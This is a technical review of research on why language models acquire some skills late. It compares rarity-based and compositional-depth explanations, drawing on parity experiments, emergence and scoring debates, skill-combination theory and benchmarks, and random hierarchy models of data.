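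The loss on such a composite should fall in steps, to levels that can be calculated from the logic. The NAND of two independent, evenly balanced inputs is true three quarters of the time, so a network that can compute neither input does best by always predicting 75% "true", at a loss of 0.81 bits. (A bit is the loss from predicting a fair coin toss.) If the network can compute one input, the answer is certain when that input is false, which is half the time, and a coin toss otherwise, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. If it can compute both inputs, the loss can fall to zero.

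One training run with 32 composite tasks showed this pattern. Each task combined a part of its own with one shared with seven other tasks. In the task the researchers examined closely, the network learned the task's own part by step 750, and the loss settled near 0.5 bits. The loss stayed there for more than 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared part, and then fell to zero. A composite skill can therefore look half learned for a long time because the network is missing one part. Minniti and colleagues note that a single run doesn't show that the network computes the two parts internally as they defined them.

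On the same task, networks sometimes learned a composite skill before its parts. The researchers trained networks on trees with two levels and varied how often the examples asked about a child compared with its parent. When children came up 1.1 times as often, the network learned the parent first in all 96 parent–child pairs. It learned the child first in 7 pairs when children came up twice as often, and in 73 when they came up five times as often. When it learned the child first, it seems to have learned the answer directly from the bits.

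These networks could take such a shortcut, while the networks trained only on 16-bit parities could not. This is probably because the child's answer depends on only four bits, and a network that finds two of them already reduces its loss. So a network must learn the parts first only if the composite is too large to learn directly and finding part of the solution does not reduce the loss. Otherwise, it can learn the composite either directly or through its parts, depending on how often the training data requires the composite and each part.

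In a larger hierarchy of 60 subtasks, the time to learn a subtask was nearly inversely proportional to how often questions about it appeared in the data, with an exponent of 0.98 where exact proportionality would give 1. Each additional level of depth multiplied the time by about 1.14, so five more levels would roughly double it, about as much as halving the subtask's frequency would. Frequency alone accounted for 91% of the variation in learning times, and adding depth raised this only to 93%, even though the task was built specifically to have depth.

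### One skill after another

In both parity tasks, the researchers controlled which parts the data contained. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied timing instead. They noticed that a network often starts to learn one skill just when it finishes another, which they called the Domino effect, and found two causes for it.

One reason a skill may be learned late is that it depends on other skills. Researchers trained a small network on three parity tasks that came up equally often. Tasks 1 and 2 each used a separate pair of bits, and task 3 was the parity of all four bits. The network began to learn task 3 right after it had mastered the other two. To test whether task 3 was slower only because it involves more bits, the researchers replaced it with a parity of four unrelated bits, which the network learned much later. Both versions of task 3 use four bits and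 came up equally often, so the network must have learned the original version earlier because it had already learned the related parts.

The other cause can delay even a skill that doesn't build on another. When the researchers trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one appearing ten times as often as the other, the rarer task also started to improve only after the network had learned the common one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long.

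The explanation lies in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. In plain gradient descent, the size of a change is proportional to the gradient, so a skill ten times rarer produces changes a tenth as large and takes about ten times as long to learn. SignGD, the simplest of the optimizers that rescale these changes, moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Until the network has learned the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly all the directions. That gradient then vanishes, the rarer skill's gradient sets the directions across the whole network, and the network learns the rarer skill at full speed. The delay is therefore the same however rare the second skill is. Adam, which is widely used for language models, falls between gradient descent and SignGD.

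The Domino model is an idealized version of this process. It assumes that each skill is far more frequent than the next, and that skills occupy the network strictly one at a time, each for a time t₀. After S training steps the network has then learned S/t₀ skills, so the number of skills grows in proportion to training steps. In the quantization model the network learns skills in parallel, and their number grows only as S^(1/(1+α)). Since both models have an excess loss proportional to n^(−α), they predict

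excess loss ∝ S^(−α) in the Domino model
excess loss ∝ S^(−α/(1+α)) in the quantization model

where α is, as before, the constant that sets how fast use frequencies fall with rank. For parameters, both predict an exponent of α. So in the Domino model the exponents for steps and parameters are equal.

| α | Skills after ten times the steps: quantization | Skills after ten times the steps: Domino | Excess loss left: quantization | Excess loss left: Domino |
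|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 8.4 times as many | 10 times as many | 84% | 83% |
| 0.35 | 5.5 times as many | 10 times as many | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 3.2 times as many | 10 times as many | 32% | 10% |

At the small α that the Pythia models suggest, the two models are almost indistinguishable in the loss. The fits compared so far don't favour either one. The Domino model does better on the refitted Chinchilla data, where the exponents were equal within the margin of error, and Liu and colleagues cite this in its favour. On the other four fits compared earlier, a prediction of equal exponents is closer than the quantization model's on the Farseer runs, but further off on the original Chinchilla fit, the Pythia models and the SK-Grid runs.

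The parity experiments give a better comparison, because the frequencies are known. In the test with 500 subtasks, the measured exponent for the fall in loss with steps was 0.45, closer to the Domino model's prediction of 0.40 than to the quantization model's 0.29. The time to learn a subtask varied as its frequency to the power −0.81, which lies between the −0.71 implied by the Domino model and the quantization model's −1. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with several settings of Adam, and for the settings that worked best, the measured exponents tended to fall between the two predictions. They did not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

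The order in which skills appear is therefore poor evidence for depth, even when one skill immediately follows another, because competition between independent skills produces the same order. Evidence for depth requires a control like the one with four unrelated bits, in which the researcher removes the parts and checks whether the model then learns the composite later.

If dependence is real, though, it can override frequency. Liu and colleagues also wrote a model in which how fast a skill is learned depends on its frequency, on how much of it the network has yet to learn, and on a factor that stays near zero until the skill's prerequisites are in place. They simulated a chain of three skills, with the rarest first and the most common last, and the network learned them in that order. The factor builds this order into the model, so the simulation shows what dependence would look like, but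 not that language models have it.

### Sudden success from steady steps

Okawa and colleagues treated the product of the parts' scores as a real property of composite skills. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) use the same multiplication in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to argue the opposite, that sudden new abilities are an illusion of scoring. They start from the observation that the loss per token falls smoothly as models get larger. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets an entire answer of k tokens right with probability q^k.

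The same formula holds for any task with k steps that must all succeed. With 50 steps, a per-step accuracy of 0.90 gives a success rate of about 0.5%, 0.95 gives 8%, 0.99 gives 60% and 0.999 gives 95%, so steady gains on each step again look like a jump in the success rate. To succeed half the time, the model must make an error on fewer than 1.4% of steps. For a task of 100 steps the limit is 0.7%, and each doubling of the number of steps halves it.

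Schaeffer and colleagues tested the account on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored whole answers, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest sizes. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models, which had seemed to fail completely, did better than chance. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

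Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under two scores. Exact string match gives credit only for a perfect answer, and multiple choice grade gives credit only if the model's most probable option is the right one. Wei and colleagues object that jumps also occur on classification tasks, but multiple choice grade can produce jumps there too. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.45 to 0.55 on a two-way choice, its score goes from 0 to 1. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers by the squared error of its probabilities, its jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

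This is convincing for the tests they examined, but tokens in an answer are not independent, as they acknowledge. If a model's errors cluster on a few hard problems, it solves more problems than the formula predicts. For example, 90% accuracy per step could mean that the model gets every step right on 90% of problems. Four models also can't show much about the shape of a curve, especially since the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

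Michaud has replied that partial progress on a task may come from a different mechanism than the one that eventually solves it. Consider 47 × 68 = 3,196. A model can guess that the answer starts with 3 by rounding the numbers to 50 and 70, and it can tell that the answer ends in 6 if it knows that 7 × 8 = 56. With two of the four digits right, it gets half credit under edit distance, although it can't multiply. If the model later learns to multiply, that could be a sudden change inside the network that the smooth score hides.

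*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports something like this in small transformers that learn arithmetic. They learn the digits in a different order from the one taught in school, because training first picks up whatever correlation between question and answer is easiest to find. For some tasks, they learn the highest digit first, since a rough estimate is enough to get it. Later learning still depended on this early progress. When the researchers disrupted the higher digits, the networks failed to learn the lower ones or took far longer, in most cases staying near chance after hundreds of thousands of steps.

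Other evidence also shows that scoring can't account for every jump. Baherwani and colleagues found that abilities appeared sharply, both during training and across model sizes, even when they measured the probability of the correct token, which is a continuous score. They could also bring out an ability before the model showed it unaided by intervening on a small set of attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases, since researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. Researchers don't yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

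The arithmetic of q^k, the chance of getting k steps right at accuracy q per step, matters more to the depth explanation than the dispute over suddenness. It means a network will learn long tasks late even if it learns every step separately and has nothing more to learn about combining them. A model that fails at a 50-step task may know every step and how to combine them, but still get 5% of steps wrong. To find out whether this is the case, one can measure the accuracy of each step on its own and compare the product with the success rate on the whole task. If the two agree, the steps account for the delay. If the model does much worse than the product, it still has to learn something about combining the steps.

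### Finding the parts

That comparison requires a list of the steps, which researchers have only when they designed the task. Okawa and colleagues chose three properties, Michaud and colleagues assigned the bits, and Minniti and colleagues drew the trees. Nobody has such a list for summarizing a contract or finding an error in a program. Liu and colleagues, who tracked 91 small tasks in language models, state the depth explanation as a testable hypothesis, that a task appears no later than the tasks that depend on it. But they too had to construct their tasks to know the dependencies.

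The network may also not use the parts that seem natural to people. In four-digit addition, a pupil works from the right and carries, but the transformers in *Shattered Compositionality* built up the answer in other orders. In the hierarchical parity task, the networks that learned a child before its parent skipped a part that the researchers had assumed. A skill's compositional depth therefore depends on both the task and how the network solves it, which can change with the training data. Without independent knowledge of the parts, a researcher can explain any late skill by calling it deep, just as a researcher using the quantization model can explain any gradual curve by assuming enough quanta.

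In their work on the Domino effect, Liu and colleagues give equations that predict the order and timing of learning from the frequencies and the dependencies. They describe the missing step, working backwards from the timing to the dependencies, as an "extremely challenging" inverse problem that they had not attempted.

Minniti and colleagues made a small-scale first attempt, training a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers of up to six digits to write out their English names, such as "three hundred forty six". Using the saved checkpoints, they grouped the network's predictions by when training improved them, which gave 13 candidate parts. A smaller model built from these parts, with 36% of the parameters, predicted the same next word as the original in 85% of cases. In a finer division into 22 parts, the later ones tended to be needed for fewer predictions and to involve changes to more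 of the network. Rarity and complexity increased together, so the order of learning in this network fits either explanation. Number names also follow a short, known set of rules, and the researchers have yet to show that the method finds the same parts in different training runs or works on ordinary text.

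## The view that combinations of skills come at little extra cost

The depth explanation is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody has a list of each skill's parts. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reasoned about combinations without such a list by assuming that a set of skills exists without specifying what they are. They concluded that as a model's loss falls, its competence at combinations closely follows its competence at single skills, and that it can handle most combinations even if they never occurred in its training data. If so, a composite skill should appear soon after its parts, and the rarity of the combination can't explain a long delay.

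### Texts that draw skills at random

Arora and Goyal divide text into pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding a piece requires k skills. They represent this as a graph with skills on one side, pieces on the other, and a line from each piece to every skill it requires. Their central assumption is that the k skills for each piece are drawn independently at random from the whole set of skills.

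They illustrate this with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To see that "they" means the councillors, a reader must resolve a pronoun, understand causes, and know something about councils and demonstrations. Another passage with an ambiguous pronoun would combine pronoun resolution with quite different skills.

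Multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", test whether the model understands a piece of text. The model's competence on a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on pieces that require that skill. Its competence on a j-tuple of skills, with j no larger than k, is the same share on pieces that require all j. A wrong answer counts against every skill the piece requires, even if only one caused the error, so the theory tends to understate competence.

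Arora and Goyal use the Chinchilla formula to connect a model's competence to its scale. They interpret the formula's floor on the loss as the unpredictability of language itself, so all of a model's misunderstandings contribute to the excess loss above that floor. They assume that the loss on the questions closely tracks this excess. Their upper limit on θ, the share of pieces the model gets wrong, then falls in proportion to the excess loss. With exponents near 0.3, increasing both parameters and data tenfold halves the excess loss, and so halves the limit on θ. They take this rate from measurements and don't explain it.

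### Halving the errors, doubling the combinations

A model that gets 5% of pieces wrong needn't have an error rate of 5% on every skill, because its mistakes may concentrate on pieces that require certain skills. Arora and Goyal therefore let the mistakes fall on any set of pieces, including the worst possible one. The random graph limits the damage. Each failed piece has lines to k randomly drawn skills, so no choice of failed pieces can direct most of these lines to the same few skills. According to their main theorem, at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, for any α and β that satisfy

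kθ · D > H(θ), with D = αβ log₂ β + (1 − αβ) log₂((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))

Here H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ) reflects how many ways there are to choose the failed pieces. The product kθD reflects how unlikely it is that a share α of the skills receives β times its fair share of the lines from those pieces. When kθD is larger than H(θ), almost certainly no choice of failed pieces produces such an imbalance.

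To extend the theorem to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the pieces two by two at random. A joined piece requires 2k skills, which they regroup as k random pairs. It counts as failed if either half failed, so the share of failures is at most 2θ. Treating each pair of skills as one composite skill gives a graph of the same form as before, so the theorem applies with 2θ in place of θ. Once scaling has halved θ, the error limit for pairs therefore equals the earlier limit for single skills. Joining j pieces gives the same result for j-tuples, with jθ in place of θ.

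For k = 8, the theorem sets these upper limits on the error rate for 80% of the skills or combinations:

| Pieces the model gets wrong | Single skills | Pairs | 4-tuples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 9% | 16% | 31% |

Each time θ halves, every limit moves one column to the right. If one scale-up (ten times the parameters and ten times the data, so about 100 times the compute) halves θ, then j-tuples need log₂ j scale-ups to reach the old limit for single skills, which means one for pairs and two for 4-tuples. Arora and Goyal also write that j orders of magnitude bring j-tuples to that level. This follows from the doubling rule but is much weaker, because the theorem gives 2^j-tuples after j orders of magnitude. Their example uses the doubling rule, with three orders of magnitude leading to 8-tuples.

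Arora and Goyal call the result slingshot generalization, meaning that a model becomes competent with less data than standard learning theory seems to require. Their main example is that models learn combinations of skills at nearly the same scale as single skills. With 10,000 skills, there are more than 10^27 different sets of eight, so a training set of 10 trillion tokens must omit nearly all of them. The theorem does not explain how a model handles the missing ones. Scaling laws describe the loss on text that the model has not seen. If that text mixes skills at random, most of it contains new combinations, so a model with a low loss on it must already handle them.

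The rate of doubling depends on the Chinchilla exponents. With the smaller exponents fitted to the Farseer runs, halving the excess loss takes about two scale-ups instead of one.

### How much the theorem guarantees

The limits in the table are loose. A model that gets 5% of pieces wrong could still fail more than half of the pieces that require a given 4-tuple, and 20% of the 4-tuples have no limit. The doubling rule also compares limits rather than actual competence, and the smaller model may have been much better at single skills than its limit implies.

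The theory also doesn't compare simple tasks with complex ones. Every piece of text requires k skills, so a test of one skill also involves k − 1 others, and a test of a pair involves k − 2 others. The theorem shows that it matters little which of the k skills a test singles out, but this doesn't imply that a model that can do one-skill tasks will soon be able to do eight-skill tasks.

The guarantee may also leave out the late-learned skills. When some skills are used more often than others, the theorem weights them by use, so "80% of skills" means the skills that make up 80% of all use. Many rare skills can fall in the remaining 20%. Arora and Goyal conclude that combinations of frequent skills emerge sooner, which agrees with the rarity explanation.

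The assumption of random mixing is doubtful, since related skills tend to occur together. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, mapped which skills occur together in instructions for language models and used the map to choose combinations for new training examples. Training on the most diverse combinations they could find lowered the score of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on WildBench, a test of complex user requests, from 45 to 35. Training on combinations from related parts of the map left the score at about 45. They attribute the drop to incoherent combinations. If real texts seldom combine distant skills, a low loss on those texts is weak evidence that a model can combine them.

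Arora and Goyal's argument needs the loss to fall in every kind of text, though it doesn't assume that mistakes are spread evenly over skills. Their theorem holds within each cluster of text, such as news or mathematics, but they acknowledge that the theory can't predict how fast the loss falls in each one. A model could halve its average excess loss mostly through progress on everyday text while its mathematics barely improved.

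### Linking skills through pairs

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, offer a possible reason why a language model can handle combinations of skills it has never seen. In their model, two skills become linked once they have appeared together often enough in the training texts. They assume that if a network can combine skill A with B, and B with C, it can also combine A with C. The network can perform a task if a chain of links connects all the skills that the task requires.

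If every pair of skills is equally likely to be linked and each skill has c links on average, the share γ of skills in the largest connected set satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

Below c = 1, the only solution is zero, so the skills form many small groups. Above c = 1, one connected set grows quickly as c rises, and it includes 58% of the skills at c = 1.5 and 94% at c = 3. With 1,000 skills, an average of three links each requires only 1,500 linked pairs out of about 500,000. After seeing those 0.3% of pairs together, the network could combine most of the others, and a task that needs four skills would succeed at least 78% of the time.

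In Arora and Goyal's theory, competence at combinations grows steadily with scale, but in Nayak and Varshney's it appears suddenly when the number of links passes the threshold. Nayak and Varshney also arrange skills in levels. A higher-level skill needs its prerequisites from the level below, and its links need more examples, so the levels pass their thresholds one after another. On a task that mixes distant levels, accuracy therefore rises in jumps separated by plateaus, and a plateau may be followed by another jump.

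Nayak and Varshney did not test their model on trained networks, and its result depends on the assumption that links carry over through chains of any length without extra training. That seems plausible for a metaphor in a text about sewing, but it is less plausible for skills that must use each other's results.

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) tested such a case on a small scale in *Skill Neologisms*. They trained a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to apply up to three operations in turn to a string of digits, such as sorting the digits and then adding 1 to each. They withheld a quarter of the three-operation combinations from training. On four-digit strings, the model got 97% of the withheld combinations right and 98% of the practised ones. On nine-digit strings, which were longer than any in training, it got 58% of the withheld combinations right and 74% of the practised ones. Its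 accuracy on single operations at that length was 84%, so if errors were independent, it would get all three operations right 59% of the time.

The new combinations were therefore about as hard as one would expect from the errors on the individual operations, which supports the view that combining skills adds little difficulty. But the model had practised the other three quarters of the triples, and each chain was only three steps long.

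### Tests of combination in natural language

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, designed *Skill-Mix* to test whether language models can produce unfamiliar combinations of skills. They compiled 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and P to Q), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. For each task they drew k skills and a topic at random, and the model had to write a text on the topic that showed all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. GPT-4 graded the texts, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. The score was the share of tasks on which the best of three attempts earned full marks.

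| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |

In these results, performance falls sharply as more skills are combined. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because an answer that misses one skill fails as a whole. GPT-4's average share of the points for skills fell only from 96% at k = 2 to 84% at k = 6. Human graders also differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

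Yu and colleagues also tested whether the successes could be copies of training text. They removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name. GPT-4's success rate at k = 5 fell to 12%. From the frequencies of the skills and topics in a large public text collection, they estimated that at most about 7% of the combinations of five skills and a topic would have occurred in training. Because the success rate was higher than this, at least some of the successes must have been new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs.

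Later models do much better on related tests, though none of these tests repeats the original one. In January 2026, Wei, Du and colleagues scored models out of 10 on tasks that needed between two and seven skills. GPT-5.2 scored 8.7 with two skills, 8.7 with six and 8.2 with seven. The much weaker Qwen2.5-7B scored about 5 however many skills a task needed. The number of skills therefore seems to have had little effect on how hard these tasks were, so GPT-5.2's steady scores may not show that it combines skills easily.

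The training results of Wei, Du and colleagues are more informative. Llama-3-8B scored −23 on WildBench after fine-tuning on 4,000 single-skill instructions, little better than its original −26. Adding 500 examples that combined two skills raised the score to 24. Using examples that combined six skills instead raised it to 27, and a mixture of all sizes raised it to 32. Most of the gain came from adding two-skill examples, which is what one would expect if practice at combining two skills carries over to larger sets. However, a language model wrote the combined examples, so better-written answers may account for some of the gain.

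Another group that includes Arora ran a more demanding test. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built tasks of two to ten steps from 558 skills in nine domains. Each step depends on the previous answer and needs a skill from a different domain than the step before. For example, a task might require a derivation, then a schedule based on its result. For comparison, the models also answered questions that needed only one skill.

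GPT-5.5's average accuracy per step fell from 72.8% on single-skill questions to 68.2% in the mixed chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 81.7% to 76.3%, and the small Qwen3-4B's from 28.4% to 15.8%. The eight frontier models lost between 4 and 10 percentage points. The most common failure at later steps was to keep using the previous step's skill and form of answer.

For the strongest models, switching between skills lowers accuracy modestly at each step. That drop is an average over steps, and a user who needs every step of a ten-step task to be right will see a much larger one.

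### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Arora and Goyal's theory, which concerns questions about a text, accounts for which skills the text requires, but not how often or in what order a model must apply them. Long multiplication needs only single-digit multiplication, addition and carrying. In the theory's terms, these form a small tuple of very common skills, so models should learn long multiplication early. Yet in *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT 55%.

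They broke each task into elementary steps and drew these as a graph to measure the number of steps in the longest chain. Besides multiplication, they used logic grid puzzles, in which a solver works out from clues who lives in which house, and a problem that involves choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent ones. Accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as problems grew. The models usually performed single steps correctly, but errors from early steps spread to later ones.

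Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it to write out its working, and when they continued training without written working for 420,000 steps. For products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size absent from the fine-tuning data, 82% of the correct final answers followed at least one error in the written working, so correct answers were less reliable evidence of skill than they seemed. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match parts of a problem to similar parts in their training data instead of learning a general procedure. They suggested that this limitation might be inherent in models that predict one word at a time.

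Current models have partly overcome this failure. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most of the models tested solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, but frontier models still can't do five-digit multiplication this way. Models can go much further with written reasoning. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of a set of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. The same model with the same skills succeeded or failed depending on whether it could spread the steps over its output.

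Small models still fail to multiply numbers of sizes that frontier models have mastered. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five models with roughly one to three billion parameters 16,991 multiplications to do without written steps, and overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 67% of the products right when neither number had more than two digits, but only 26.5% when both had three. Its answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even in 93% of cases, compared with 44% expected by chance. The model had learned a good deal about the answers but could not compute them reliably.

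The best current models also solve most logic puzzles. In tests by He and colleagues, which drew partly on logic grid puzzles, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 95% to 97% on logic alone and 89% to 95% inside mixed chains. Smaller models did far worse. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 13% on logic alone.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) found in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* that length remains a problem even for frontier models. The models had to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, a model received the terms found so far and fresh data, and had to cancel the effect of all the known terms before it could identify the next one. The operations stayed the same, but each step needed more of them. The success rate collapsed as the formula grew longer, earlier in small models than in frontier ones. It did not collapse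 when the models could write and run code.

The models could write a program for the task, so they knew the procedure and could combine its parts, but they failed to carry it out themselves as the number of operations grew. Arora and Goyal's theory has no variable for the number of operations, so this failure doesn't contradict their theorem. It does show why we can't use the theorem to predict when a model will learn long calculations.

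## Theories in which frequency and complexity act together

The quantization model assumes that every skill needs the same number of examples, however complicated the skill is. Other researchers think frequency and complexity together determine how much training a skill requires. On this view, a model can learn a rare, simple skill at the same point in training as a common, complicated one, so rarity and depth can both explain why some skills appear late. How much each contributes is still an open question.

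One theory measures complexity by the number of levels in a hierarchy, another by the number of independent features a task involves, and a third by how tightly a set of facts constrains an answer. Only the number of levels is close to compositional depth.

### A grammar with synonyms

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a method for generating artificial data with a hierarchical structure like that of sentences or pictures. Each example starts from a label, such as "portrait". A rule replaces the label with a string of s symbols, which might stand for a face, a body and a background. Further rules replace each of these with s simpler symbols, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the symbols from the last level. With s = 2 and L = 3, one label becomes two symbols, then four, then eight.

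Every level has v possible symbols, and every symbol has m alternative rules, so m different strings can stand for the same symbol. The researchers call these strings synonyms. The rules are random, except that no string stands for two symbols. The network has to work out the label from the bottom symbols. L measures compositional depth, because a network that works its way up must apply L sets of rules, each to the results of the one before.

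Memorising the inputs is impractical. With 25 labels, 25 symbols per level, 25 rules per symbol and s = 2, there are 390,625 possible inputs at two levels and about 153 billion at three. In tests with two levels, networks with a single hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs. Deep networks needed only about v·m^L examples to cut their error to a tenth of that of random guessing. That formula gives 15,625 examples at two levels and 390,625 at three. The three-level figure is about three in every million possible inputs.

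Deep networks manage this by finding the synonyms. Two strings that stand for the same symbol have the same statistical association with every label, so a network can group them and treat each group as one symbol. This shortens the input by a factor of s, and the network can then repeat the procedure. To check this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. The swaps stopped affecting this activity at the same amount of training data at which the network learned the task.

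The factor m^L arises because the association between a bottom string and the label is weak, and each extra level weakens it further by adding a choice among m alternatives between them. The variance of this association across strings is about 1/(v³·m^(L+1)). An estimate from P examples also contains sampling noise, with a variance of about 1/(v²·m·P). The two variances are equal when P is v·m^L, and the association stands out from the noise once P exceeds that value.

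In this task, a network needs about the same amount of data to learn every level. Grouping the strings at the lowest level is the hardest step because they are furthest from the label, and a network with enough data for that step also has enough for the steps above it. Depth delays the skill because it makes the evidence for the lowest parts harder to detect, not because the network needs more data for each successive level.

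### What a rare rule costs

In the original model, all m rules for a symbol are equally common. Cagnetta and colleagues combined the hierarchy with power-law frequencies in 2025 by letting the rules at one level differ in frequency, so that each symbol has a few common synonyms and many rare ones. Call f the share of the time that a rule applies when its symbol comes up. To learn the rule, a network needs about

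v · m^(L−1) / f

examples. If all rules are equally common, f is 1/m and the formula reduces to v·m^L. The derivation is the same comparison of signal and noise. A rarer string has a weaker association with the label, which makes its variance smaller by f², but its sampling noise is also smaller, by f, so one factor of f remains.

With v = m = 25, the formula gives these numbers of examples:

| Levels | Rule used 40% of the time | Rule used 4% of the time | Rule used 0.4% of the time |
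|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 3 | 39,000 | 390,000 | 3.9 million |
| 4 | 980,000 | 9.8 million | 98 million |

A network needs ten times as many examples to learn a rule that is ten times rarer, and 25 times as many to learn one with an extra level of hierarchy. Neither factor alone determines the order of learning. The network first learns a rule that applies 4% of the time in a two-level hierarchy, then one that applies 40% of the time in a three-level hierarchy, then one that applies 0.4% of the time in a two-level hierarchy.

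The formula also implies that the network must see a string at a given place about m^(L−1) times before it learns the rule behind it, because the string appears there in about one of every v/f examples. That is 25 times at two levels, 625 at three and 15,625 at four. In the quantization model, the corresponding number is τ, which is the same for every quantum. The quantization model's account of data is therefore the special case in which all skills are equally deep.

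How much each additional level slows learning depends on the number of synonyms, m, which has no obvious value for ordinary skills. The slowdown factor may be much lower than 25. In the hierarchical parity task of Minniti and colleagues, an additional level multiplied the learning time by only about 1.14.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula with convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring symbols layer by layer, on two-level data with 25 symbols and 25 rules per symbol. The measured error followed the prediction closely. An input contains s^(L−1) strings, and the network must know the rule behind every one of them to be sure of the label. With enough data, the error is therefore proportional to

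s^(L−1) · (P / (v·m^(L−1)))^(−α/(1+α))

where α sets how fast the frequencies of the rules fall with their rank. The exponent is the one that Hutter derived for a learner that only remembers. On a doubly logarithmic plot, rarity sets the slope of the curve, while the hierarchy sets how much data the network needs before the decline begins. With α = 1, four times the data halves the error at any depth, but the decline starts at around 625 examples with two levels and 15,625 with three. The curves looked much the same when the researchers put the unequal frequencies at a different level.

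In this task, the learning curves for a shallow and a deep skill have the same slope as pure memorisation, although the deep skill needs 25 times as much data for the same progress. Depth could therefore still have a large effect even when a measured slope matches the rarity explanation.

### Predicting the next token

The hierarchy also sets the slope when a model predicts tokens, as language models do, instead of labels. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained transformers to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the others. Without labels, a network has to relate the symbols to one another. Neighbouring symbols often come from the same symbol one level up, while distant ones may share an ancestor only many levels up.

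To learn the tree up to level ℓ, a network needs about v·m^(2ℓ−1) examples. Each further level multiplies the number needed by m² instead of m, because it adds choices of rules on two branches, one from the shared ancestor down to the last symbol and one from that ancestor down to the symbol that helps to predict it. With v = 32 and m = 8, and leaving out a constant factor, the thresholds are 256 examples for one level, about 16,000 for two and about a million for three. Unlike in the task with labels, the network learns the lower levels well before the higher ones.

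The loss falls in steps because each new level the network learns lets it use more of the preceding text. Transformers trained on three-level data showed steps at roughly the predicted amounts of data. When the researchers shortened the context, the loss stopped falling at the step that required the missing symbols.

Over many levels, the steps follow a power law. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, each step cuts the excess loss to a quarter of its previous value and takes 64 times as much data as the one before, so the excess loss falls as P^(−1/3). As in the quantization model, sudden gains add up to a smooth average, but here depth, not rarity, determines the spacing between them.

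Cagnetta and colleagues then gave the lowest rules unequal frequencies in this task as well. Their formula for the data required is again a product. From the second level up, each additional level takes about m² times as much data, and a rule ten times rarer takes ten times as much. Transformers trained on four-level data followed the predicted line, with the same slope, whether all eight rules for a symbol were equally common or a single rule applied every time. A rare rule needs the same multiple of extra data at every level, so rarity makes each step more gradual without changing the ratio of data between successive steps.

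The researchers concluded that the hierarchical structure of language is a prime candidate for explaining the scaling laws of language models. Their test provides only weak evidence about rare skills, though. Only one level had unequal frequencies, and they expect the same slope when every level does, but they did not test this. The data also had only eight rules per symbol, so it had no counterpart to the long tail of facts in ordinary text, some of which appear once in billions of tokens.

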